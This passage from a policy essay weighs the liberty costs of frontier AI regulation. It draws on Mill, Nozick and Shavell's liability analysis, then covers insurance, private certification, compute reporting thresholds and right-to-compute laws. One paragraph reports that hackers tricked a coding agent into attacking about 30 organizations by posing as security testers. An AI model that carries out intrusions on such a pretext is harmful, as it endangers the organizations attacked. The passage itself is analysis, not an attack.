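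He explains directness partly by how physical the compulsion is and partly by domination, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere at will and without effective check. The two often occur together, as in forced labor, but not always. Conscription under a general law controls people's bodies but leaves little to any official's whim. An official who can delay whichever model he likes uses no physical compulsion, but the developer depends heavily on his goodwill.

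If Congress changed the license rule in the table so that any company could claim a license by passing published tests, the license could still be worse for an established developer than a discretionary 30-day delay, depending on how much domination counts. To illustrate with invented scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is the worst, the delay might get 1 for the importance of the closed option, 1 for the lack of alternatives and 3 for directness. The license might get 3, 2 and 1. With equal weights, the license is worse, by 6 points to 5. If directness counts double, the delay is worse, by 8 to 7. Zwolinski gives no formula that would rule out either result.

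Carter doubts that domination should count separately. In his interview with Costella, he argues that if a power reduces freedom only when someone is reasonably likely to use it, domination adds nothing to the ordinary idea of interference, and that if the mere possibility of use is enough, almost everyone is completely unfree. Carter would therefore worry very little about a power to suspend models if officials were very unlikely to use it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known defender of freedom as the absence of domination, would ask whether officials could use it arbitrarily and get away with it. A quick hearing and an appeal to a court, like those in the FRONTIER Act, would partly address his concern.

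People can also disagree about how to combine burdens on different groups. A 30-day delay might put one startup out of business and slightly inconvenience each of 100 million users. The users' combined loss could be larger than the startup's, even though the startup bears the heaviest burden of any single party. Zwolinski does not say whether to compare total losses or the heaviest individual burdens. A license rule makes the comparison harder because some of the companies it burdens most may never exist, so nobody can ask them what they would have built.

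## Risk to other people as a ground for control before harm occurs

Most defenders of liberty agree that third parties have some claim to protection from a dangerous AI model. They disagree about how likely the harm must be before the state may intervene, and about who should bear the burden of intervention if the danger turns out not to be real.

### Mill and the sale of poisons

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote *On Liberty* (1859) to defend "one very simple principle", now called the harm principle. Under this principle, society may force an adult to act or refrain from acting only to prevent harm to others. It may try to persuade him that something is bad for him, but it may not compel him for his own good.

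Mill's harm principle lets officials act before damage occurs, so it does not protect a developer merely because its model has hurt nobody. Mill wrote that a case leaves "the province of liberty" as soon as there is "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public. Liberty still covers conduct that breaks no specific duty and visibly hurts nobody in particular except the person himself. On his view, society may punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but not a man who is merely drunk, even if drinking makes him less useful to everyone else.

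Mill accepts a risk to the public as a ground for control, so nobody has to name in advance the people a dangerous model would hurt. His requirement that the risk be "definite" is harder to apply, because he never explains how probable the risk must be or how good the evidence for it must be.

Mill denied that harm to others always justifies interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination harms the losers, but society rightly allows it. By the same reasoning, the state cannot justify stopping the release of a better model just because it would ruin a rival developer.

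In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill calls selling goods to the public "a social act", which society may in principle regulate. He favored free trade because it gives buyers cheaper and better goods, and he considered this separate from the argument for individual liberty. When a government makes a product hard to get, he thought the liberty at stake was the buyer's, not the seller's. If he was right, the main liberty-based objection to blocking a model's release belongs to those who wanted to use it, such as a hospital or a programmer. The developer would have to argue that the restriction does not achieve its purpose. However, a company that gives its model weights away is not trading, and it might appeal to freedom of expression, which Mill defended more strictly.

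Mill's discussion of poisons comes closest to the problem of dangerous models. If people used poison only for murder, he would ban it. Since they also use it for innocent purposes, he looks for a rule that hinders murderers without hindering everyone else. He accepts warning labels but rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain. He prefers a register in which the seller records the time, the buyer's name and address, the quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. Keeping this register would delay honest buyers by only a few minutes and would provide evidence against murderers.

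Identity checks on customers and logs of what they do with a model resemble Mill's register of poison sales, and a license resembles the medical certificate he opposed, so Mill seems to favor the milder rules. But the register works because most poisoners fear getting caught. It would not deter a terrorist who expects to die, and knowing who asked for help with a pathogen would not undo a pandemic. A company that publishes its model's weights could not keep a register, because anyone can run a copy in private. A release license is also less burdensome than the certificate in one respect, since the agency reviews a model once rather than each time someone wants to use it.

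Mill thought that governments abuse the power to prevent crime much more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. He still accepted licenses for places that sell alcohol to drink on the premises, because trouble often starts there. He would let officials restrict the trade to people of known respectability and withdraw a license after repeated breaches of the peace. But he opposed limiting the number of pubs to keep people from temptation, which he said treated workers as children or savages. By analogy, an agency might revoke the license of a developer that kept letting criminals misuse its models, but it should not ration licenses because officials think people rely on AI too much.

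### Nozick on risk and compensation

Mill judged rules by their effects on people's lasting interests, so he could treat risk as a matter of degree. Starting from natural rights makes that harder. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. A punch crosses that boundary, and Nozick asks whether an act that will probably hurt nobody crosses it too.

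One answer is to forbid any act whose expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, exceeds a fixed threshold. But people who believe in natural rights usually say that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the threshold would have to be tiny. A one-in-a-billion chance of destroying a $10 million building is an expected loss of one cent, and by that standard hardly anyone could fly a plane. Nozick could not find a principled way to set the threshold.

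He could not forbid all risk, because that would rule out mines and railways. The people who run them cannot get consent beforehand, since they do not know whom they will hurt. But he also rejected a rule that people may do anything as long as they pay for the damage. Suppose someone tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that he will give you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month in fear, and if he then left you alone, you would get nothing for that fear. Some injuries are also beyond compensation, and the person who causes an injury may not have the money to pay for it.

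That leaves three ways of dealing with a risky act:

1. Forbid it, and punish anyone who does it even if no harm results.
2. Permit it if the person pays those who are actually harmed.
3. Permit it if the person pays everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

Soares proposes that AI companies pay people in advance for endangering them. Nozick thought this kind of arrangement the fairest but probably too expensive to run, because somebody would have to measure every risk and pay every person. Paying only the victims is much cheaper, but it fails when the person who caused the harm can't pay. Nozick asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" Yet he saw that forbidding people to take risks when they couldn't pay for the harm would punish many who never hurt anyone. A driver with epilepsy, for example, might never have an accident.

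His solution is that the public may forbid such a person to drive but must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. He calls this the principle of compensation. It covers only people whom the prohibition leaves badly off compared with others. If a manufacturer wants to use a very efficient process that might injure the neighbors, they may stop him without compensating him for his lost profits.

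Suppose an agency orders a developer to hold back a finished model for three months because tests suggest that it could help someone make a pathogen. A company that can go on selling its older models is in the manufacturer's position, and Nozick would give it no compensation. A startup with no other product has a better claim. Nozick thought that someone who could earn a living only by a dangerous process might deserve compensation, though he called such a case an extravagant supposition, and the startup's engineers could probably find other jobs. Even if the startup qualified, the public would owe it only enough to remove its special disadvantage, which might mean covering its payroll until the order expired, but not the profits it had hoped to make.

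The developer could object that officials stopped the model only because they could not tell whether it was dangerous. Nozick takes this objection seriously in the case of the epileptic driver, where he asks why a harmless driver should bear the full burden of other people's inability to identify him. His first reason for treating the manufacturer differently is that almost everyone drives and hardly anyone uses the special process. He admits that this depends on how one describes the activity. Training a frontier model is rare, for example, but it is also a way of making software, which millions of people do. Because of this problem, Nozick relies instead on how much the prohibition disadvantages someone, which is easier to judge but still vague.

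Many libertarians think Nozick had already conceded too much. The Stanford philosopher Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes Rothbard's complaint that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". Warren adds that Nozick would let an area's dominant protection agency, the forerunner of the state in his theory, forbid private methods of punishing its clients merely because it did not know whether those methods were reliable. The same reasoning would let officials ban any untested AI model.

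Warren would instead allow force only against actions that a reasonable person would see as the start of an attack. This covers an armed robber breaking into a house but not a group of known robbers meeting for pizza, even though the meeting makes a robbery more likely. The line is clear, but Warren concedes that it doesn't obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. A frontier training run is much more like a dangerous experiment than a break-in. Warren would also permit people to stop a mad scientist who was about to destroy the world, but they could act on this permission only if they knew what he was about to do.

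### Lawsuits after harm or rules before it

Most opponents of licensing would rather let injured people sue. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do
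- whether victims would actually sue it
- how much each system costs to run

On the first point, lawsuits usually have the advantage, because a company knows its own product better than officials do. Frontier AI is a mixed case, because the developer knows more about how it trained a model, but a government may hold secret information about who is trying to build weapons. The next two points favor regulation. A catastrophe could cost more than any company is worth, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Running costs favor lawsuits, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while an agency has to pay its inspectors every year. But with only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, that cost should be small compared with the possible losses.

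Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the problem into a formula. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p* the probability of an accident given that spending, *h* the harm, *y* the company's assets, and *q* the probability that victims sue after an accident. Society wants to keep the total of *x* + *p* × *h* as low as possible. The company wants to minimize

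*x* + *p* × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

because it cannot lose more than it owns, and loses nothing if nobody sues.

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $50 billion in harm, and a $600 million precaution would remove the danger. The expected harm is 2 percent of $50 billion, or $1 billion, so the precaution leaves society $400 million better off on average. But if the company is worth $20 billion, it can lose no more than that. Its expected liability is 2 percent of $20 billion, or $400 million, so it saves $200 million on average by skipping the precaution.

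| Whose calculation | Expected loss without the precaution | Is the $600 million precaution worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 billion | Yes |
| Company worth $20 billion, certain to face suit | $400 million | No |
| Company that can pay in full, certain to face suit | $1 billion | Yes |
| Company that can pay in full, with a 50 percent chance of facing suit | $500 million | No |

The company would need assets of at least $30 billion before fear of lawsuits alone persuaded it to take the precaution. Several frontier developers are worth far more than that and could pay for a $50 billion disaster. But the last row shows that even the richest company would skip the precaution if victims had less than a 60 percent chance of tracing the harm to it and suing. The formula assumes that companies care only about money, though they have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations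 and their employees' consciences.

Regulation also has a weakness in Shavell's model, because officials cannot tell companies apart and must set one standard for all of them. Suppose they require the precaution from five developers, and only two have models that pose the 2 percent risk. The five spend $3 billion to prevent $2 billion in expected harm. For the rule to break even, at least three of the models would have to pose that risk.

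Shavell therefore thought it was usually best to combine liability and regulation. If lawsuits remain possible, the riskiest companies will do more than the rule requires, and officials can set a lower standard that wastes less of the safer companies' money. The combination stops helping once the threat of lawsuits is too weak to make any company exceed the standard. The abstract of the published version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984), likewise says that neither method is necessarily better than the other. Amodei's wish to keep existing liability alongside federal rules fits this analysis.

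None of this shows that a developer should need a license. In Shavell's model, a company must meet the standard before it may start its activity, but an agency could get the same result by publishing a required precaution and imposing a large enough fine on any company that ignored it. Approval in advance is more useful when officials must examine the AI model before they can specify the precaution, or when a company could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed that it had broken the rule.

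### The public-safety case

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early argument that frontier AI fits this description. Its 24 contributors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. They argued that a model can have dangerous abilities that its developer does not expect or detect, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model after release, and that dangerous models can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards. They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release of frontier models and perhaps their development.

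If AI models can develop dangerous abilities unpredictably, lawsuits come too late, because a court can award damages but cannot take back a model that thousands of people have copied. But this unpredictability is also a reason to doubt that officials could license training runs sensibly, as Law & Liberty argued.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) acknowledged that its evidence was thin. Models then in use did not appear dangerous enough to meet its definition of "frontier AI", which covered models that *could* have severely dangerous abilities. One of its examples was a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers told it to look for poisons, but that system was narrow and the proposed rules covered only general-purpose models. Its proposals required governments to act on a forecast, which Mill might not have counted as a definite risk.

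The evidence about hacking had improved by 2026. Amodei cites the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found as proof that frontier models could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. But attackers must still exploit a flaw after finding it, and defenders can use the same ability. Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested that automated searches for flaws might eventually help defenders more than attackers, if defenders could repair the flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. Holding back a model like Mythos Preview could therefore prevent some attacks while leaving other flaws undiscovered.

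There is also evidence that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can break into other people's systems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The victims had little hope of suing the hackers, which supports the case for regulation. But the hackers had tricked the agent by pretending to be security testers, and Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring how customers used a product it had already released. The episode is therefore at least as good an argument for monitoring and incident reporting as for approval before release. People also chose the targets, so the episode does not show an agent attacking anyone on its own initiative.

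The other dangers on Amodei's list are predictions. He believes biological risks "may soon follow" and serious risks from AI acting autonomously may not be far behind. Someone who accepts Mill's standard could therefore conclude that officials already have grounds to test models for hacking ability, but should still have to justify blocking a model for other reasons.

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the modern economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. The aviation comparison is a persuasive argument for outside inspection, because passengers cannot inspect an engine, just as people who might suffer from a cyberattack cannot inspect a model. In one way the case for controlling AI is stronger, because passengers at least choose to fly. But aviation inspectors can rely on decades of crash investigations and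 a mature understanding of why metal breaks. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier models, so a regulator could have the Federal Aviation Administration's powers but lack its knowledge. Amodei thinks the comparison may soon understate the danger, and that the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear materials.

### Doubtful probabilities and lost benefits

The 2 percent in the worked example is invented, and the result depends on it. At 1.2 percent, the $600 million precaution only breaks even, and at 1 percent it wastes $100 million on average. Nobody can currently measure the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent.

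A supporter of advance control can reply with Huemer's point that a tiny probability is enough to justify a precaution when the possible harm is huge. If the harm were $100 trillion, slightly less than the world's annual output, the precaution would pay for itself at a probability of six in a million. The calculation is valid, but it also gives some support to Rothbard's complaint, because almost anyone can imagine a scenario that likely, and officials who had to guard against all such scenarios would always have more to forbid.

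Regulators can rely less on speculation by asking for evidence about the particular model. If a model helps untrained volunteers complete difficult steps in making a pathogen during a test, that result is a stronger reason for worry than a hypothetical scenario. Regulators should also have to show that the precaution would reduce the risk, since a delay that lets a foreign company release a similar model first may protect nobody. Even so, test results don't establish how probable the harm is.

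The example also ignores what the public loses while it waits. If delaying the model deprives users of more than $400 million in benefits, the precaution leaves society worse off. Amodei takes this kind of loss seriously in medicine. He says that new drugs typically spend seven or eight years going through American or European regulators, partly because the system assumes that most drugs will not work, and he wants agencies to approve AI-designed treatments faster. He distinguishes AI from medicine by saying that AI brings new dangers very quickly, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration mainly risk being too slow. But a critic may ask why an AI agency would not become just as slow after a few decades.

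### Strict liability, insurance and private certification

One alternative is strict liability, under which a developer must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Under the more common rule of negligence, victims have to show that the developer was careless. Strict liability would spare judges from deciding which precautions a frontier developer should have taken. But it would not change the company's decision in the worked example, because the calculation already assumes that the company has to pay whenever its model causes harm and victims sue. The company would still have only $20 billion to pay them with.

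Compulsory insurance deals with that problem more directly. If the law required the company to carry $50 billion of coverage, a fair premium would be about $1 billion without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so the company would save money by spending $600 million on the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check that the company took the precaution. In a later article on companies that cannot pay for the harm they do, Shavell points to existing asset or insurance requirements for driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking.

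Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but an insurer of frontier models would have to guess at the 2 percent, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt it. If no insurer would sell a policy, the requirement would amount to a ban, imposed by private companies that owe the developer no hearing or explanation. Since 1957 the United States has required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and has limited what they must pay after an accident, but a federal agency also licenses the plants.

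Dean Ball, the libertarian who makes an exception for catastrophic misuse, would use private inspectors instead. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from ordinary injury lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but not from claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards against competing by lowering their standards. They would certify companies rather than individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and thresholds based on training compute had already missed some of the most capable ones.

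A developer that refused certification would remain under existing law, so Ball's proposal is an offer rather than a threat on most accounts of coercion. But the government would be offering the developer protection by taking away other people's right to sue. A stranger injured by a criminal who used a certified model could not sue the developer, even though she never agreed to give up that right. Nozick's second option allows a risky act if its victims are compensated, but she would be compensated only if she could collect from the criminal.

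*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) offers an economic argument for the exchange. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that courts make mistakes and that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from entering a market or trying new things. If an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company, they conclude, it may be worth setting safety standards in advance and, in some situations, protecting companies that meet them from lawsuits altogether. But Shavell's analysis suggests that a company with no lawsuits to fear has no financial reason to do more than the certifier asks.

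In the worked example, protection from lawsuits is worth at most $400 million to a company with $20 billion in assets, because that is all the liability it expects. If certification required the $600 million precaution, the company would do better to stay out, unless it gained enough from avoiding legal bills or reassuring its customers. Congress could change this by requiring uncertified developers to buy $50 billion of insurance at a premium of about $1 billion. Certification would then be the cheaper option, but a company that refused it would be worse off than under present law, which would turn Ball's offer into a threat.

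## Compute reporting: what is disclosed and what it costs in liberty

Officials can't test a dangerous model, demand insurance for it or hold it back unless they know somebody is building it, and compute reporting would give them that information. It is also one of the mildest duties a developer could face, since a company can go on training after it files its report. Most objections therefore concern what officials might do with the reports, or what they would have to do to catch companies that don't file them.

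### Counting the arithmetic

Legislators want to single out dangerous models, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. The developer knows in advance roughly how much compute the training will take, because it has to reserve the chips and pay for the power. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so legislators can use a compute threshold to identify the models likely to be most capable before anyone has tested them.

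For a language model, engineers usually estimate training compute with the formula

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, or weights), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the chips multiply each parameter by some number and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* counts only those.

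Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost ten times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and 4 percent below the 10²⁶ used in American rules. Another 2 trillion tokens would put the model over the American threshold, though 5 percent more data would probably not make it much more dangerous.

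The formula normally covers only pretraining, the main stage of training. Developers then train the model further, for example to follow instructions and reason through problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) reports that industry observers put this later stage at 10 to 20 percent of total training compute and expected its share to grow. If the company's 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP were only 90 percent of the total, the full figure would be about 1.07 × 10²⁶, which would put the model over the American line.

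### What governments have asked for

President Biden ordered the first American compute reports in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies to find out whether industry can meet national defense needs. The Commerce Department sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent version that September (Federal Register, 2024).

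Under the proposal, a company would have had to notify the department every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The same rule covered acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster that size needs roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and at full speed it could finish a 10²⁶ run in under 12 days.

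The department would then have sent the company questions about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company guarded them, and what happened when testers tried to make the model do something dangerous. The company would have had 30 days to answer. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized the rule, and the quarterly reports never began.

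A second proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to tell the Commerce Department about transactions that could let a foreigner train a large model useful for cyberattacks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). Trump had ordered the identity checks in January 2021, and Biden's order extended them to foreign resellers and added the reports on AI training (Arnold & Porter, 2024). This rule also stalled, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025.

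The European duty is in force. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The company may argue that the model poses no systemic risk even though it is above the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it does pose systemic risk.

American states use compute only to decide which companies their laws cover, so no developer has to tell California that it has begun a training run. Illinois combines a compute test with a $500 million revenue test (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). California and New York do the same.

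| Rule | Compute threshold | What officials receive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal | 10²⁶ operations in a training run, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ per second | Quarterly notices, then answers to questions | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice of each model above the threshold | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later training | Incident reports; from large developers, also summaries of risks from internal use | In force |
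| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶, including later training | Incident reports; from large developers, also an ownership statement | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### Trade secrets

Compute reports contain information that rivals and spies would want, such as when a developer plans its next big training run and how it guards its model weights. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it, but wanted companies to send their first notices by email. The Defense Production Act makes it a crime for officials to leak companies' confidential answers, though the president may release them if he decides that keeping them secret would harm national defense.

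A company that reports to the government can no longer keep that information from the state, and it runs some risk of a leak, but competitors and former employees gain no right to use what it reports. Defenders of reporting often compare it with tax returns, which impose the same loss on taxpayers every year, and with the accounts that banks and listed companies file. Followers of Rothbard regard taxation as aggression, so the comparison with tax returns will not reassure them.

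For everyone else, the comparison works well as far as paperwork goes. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year altogether. Shared among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. (Some developers may also object to being made to speak at all, which is a matter for free-speech law.)

The comparison with tax reporting is weaker when it comes to the purpose of the questions. A tax office mostly asks for what it needs to work out a tax. The Commerce Department could have asked for any other information about a model's safety or about risks to national security, and its list of topics was explicitly incomplete. It also argued that military suppliers would need the best models and that the government had to make sure those models were available, a reason that had little to do with protecting the public.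 Another part of the Defense Production Act lets a president make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. A developer that wanted nothing to do with weapons would have had good reason to dislike describing its next model to the department, even if the information never leaked.

### Catching companies that do not report

A reporting rule is of little use if the companies that officials most want to know about can ignore it. Adam Thierer has warned that stopping developers from training frontier systems without a permit would take "Orwellian" surveillance, according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. He was talking about licensing, but officials would have the same problem finding a company that failed to report.

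Officials could currently find a large training cluster fairly easily from chip sales, power contracts or satellite photographs, without examining anybody's personal computer. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips uses more electricity than 100,000 American homes. Detection would become harder if developers learned to train equally powerful models on far fewer chips, or spread a training run thinly over many sites.

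The cloud proposal is better evidence for Thierer's worry. To find the few foreigners who might be training large models, cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those who only wanted to host a website. To tell who was foreign, they would have had to ask American customers for information too. Crowell & Moring note that companies would have had to report transactions they had "reason to believe" were covered, and could have faced civil or criminal penalties for not complying. A cautious company would have watched its customers closely and reported too much. Mill expected poison sellers to keep a register of purchases, but not to guess what their customers were planning.

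Thierer also doubts that China would follow the same rules. This is a stronger objection to licensing than to reporting, because licensing can hold back an American company while its Chinese rivals carry on. American officials still learn about American models from reports, whatever China does.

### Fixed thresholds and faster chips

Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for fewer restrictions on new technology, imagine a family being told that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They accept that the compute threshold in SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only the largest developers. But they fear that this threshold would have made lower ones easier to pass later.

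A family's server would come nowhere near the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. One H100 chip, running constantly at full speed, would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and a chip a hundred times faster would need 32. But Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. A hundred H100 chips could pass that in 12 days, and some university laboratories have that many. Among researchers, scientists in a field that officials consider dangerous therefore probably have the most to fear from a compute threshold.

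Falling prices are a slower problem. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years, and many more companies could afford one. SB 1047 dealt with this by adding a second test, under which a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train.

Defenders usually answer that officials can raise a threshold. Biden told the Commerce Department to keep its threshold up to date, the European Commission can amend its own, and California's technology department has to recommend changes every year from 2027. But officials can usually lower a threshold too, and they may do neither. The comparison with financial reporting helps defenders on paperwork but weakens this answer. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure that dates from the early 1970s and stayed the same for more than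 fifty years while prices rose about sevenfold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that compute thresholds also fail to cover some models that they should. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. Its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Such models also perform better when given more time to reason about a question, which adds nothing to their training compute.

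They add that it is unclear whether the number should include work lost when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, computation that another model used to write some of the training data, or computation a model uses to keep learning after its release. Companies near the threshold would choose convenient answers, and regulators who expected this might start auditing how the companies train their models. A duty to report one number could then bring inspectors into the company, which would be much more intrusive than the report.

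### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the compute trigger and regulate large developers as companies. Their sample text would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They compare this with American banking law, which often regulates banks according to their size because banks change their products constantly and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Product-by-product approval suits drugs better, because a pill does not normally become riskier after it leaves the factory.

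A spending test would leave universities, startups and home servers alone, and it would change less often than a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want regulators to see dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a badly guarded research secret or an employee who sabotages a safety system. They reject the alternative of a law that applies once a model shows dangerous abilities, because developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

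Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could be more intrusive than a compute report for the companies it covers. Regulators would have grounds to ask about staff vetting, internal security and unreleased research, none of which a company reveals by reporting the size of a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which duties should apply, and the loss of liberty depends mostly on those duties. They estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers, so a spending test would be no closer to Hayek's ideal of general rules than a compute threshold is.

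The spending test is also hard to define. The sample text covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching typical human reasoning across many subjects, and a company could dispute whether a given project had that aim. But accountants are used to arguments about what counts as research spending, and a company has to keep the records anyway.

SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches, since its heavier duties depend on both training compute and revenue. A laboratory that spent $2 billion but had no revenue would be exempt from those duties, although it would be well over Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold.

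### From a report to a license

People who think a quarterly form is harmless may still oppose it because it could lead to licensing. An agency that knows who is training large models, and where, has already done part of a licensing agency's work. Barkley and Chinault call compute thresholds a "permission slip precedent" for this reason.

Some evidence supports them. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of some advanced models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* points out that the rule identified those models by training compute, as Biden's 2023 order had. In 15 months, the same kind of threshold had gone from triggering a report to triggering a license. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

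Later events count against the theory that reporting leads to licensing. Trump ended the reporting program before it had properly begun, and his own administration still began a license-like review of new models in 2026, so officials evidently did not need compute reports to introduce one. Reporting might even make licensing less likely, if the reports showed that most large training runs were harmless. Without reports, alarmed officials would have to choose between doing nothing and stopping everybody.

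### Right-to-compute laws

Opponents of compute thresholds have also tried to block them in advance. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It protects computers, software, algorithms, networks, sensors and encryption, and requires the government to justify any state or local law, permit, test or condition that restricts their ordinary use.

Montana's courts would have to ask whether a restriction serves an interest "of the highest order" that the government could not protect by less restrictive means. The Montana Legislature's examples of such interests include preventing fraud, protecting children from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances from data centers. Catastrophic risk is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. The act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, so its sponsors did not regard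 every duty as a violation of the right.

The act leaves patent, copyright and trade secret law untouched, so the right to compute would not protect a Montanan who ran a stolen copy of a developer's model on his own computer. Robert Hale would have noticed that the legislature demanded a compelling reason for restrictions that protect the public but not for these intellectual property laws, which protect the industry.

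Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) lists similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, apparently based on a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. As of May 2026, Montana's was the only one on the list that had become law. New Hampshire's House had already killed a constitutional amendment on the subject, and Citizens Count records that the state's 2026 bill ended in "interim study", meaning further study instead of a vote to pass it. Ohio's bill had left committee but had not passed the House by August, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page.

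Thierer (2026), in *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*, told Ohio legislators that light regulation explains why America has 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies and Europe has two. Europe also has many languages and less venture capital, so regulation can hardly explain the whole difference. Nor do his figures show that a reporting duty would drive anyone away. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes these bills, told Route Fifty that her right to compute ends where the government has "legitimate" reasons to regulate. The bills' supporters could agree that the right has limits, but they disagree with her about how good the government's reasons have to be.

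These laws could not block a federal reporting rule, and it is unclear whether they would block a state one. A company that has to file a form can still use its computers as it likes, so a court might find no restriction. But if training without a report were illegal, the report would be a condition of using the computers, which Montana's definition covers. ALEC seems to expect some effect, since in urging New Hampshire to pass its bill, it cited the "extensive reporting" that companies might otherwise face.

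Even if a court applied the strict test, a reporting duty would be much more likely to survive than a license, because the state could say that it had already picked the milder option. To defend a license, the state would have to explain why reports were not enough.

Another weakness of the Montana act is that it protects computing only "for lawful purposes". A state that banned unreported training could argue that such training is no longer lawful, so the act doesn't protect it. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would let every restriction escape the test. The court would then have to decide what counts as lawful without relying on the disputed restriction.

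Ohio's bill, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, is broader in one way, because it protects developing AI systems as well as owning and using computers. But it would bind only state agencies and local governments, and its definition of a state agency excludes the Ohio General Assembly, so legislators could still pass a reporting law like California's.

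## Licenses as prior restraint: the free-speech objection in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution binds every government in the country, whereas right-to-compute laws bind only the states that pass them. It forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they publish. If a developer could persuade a court that releasing a model is a kind of publishing, it would have a much stronger case against a release license than it would by appealing to property rights.

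### Permission to build and permission to publish

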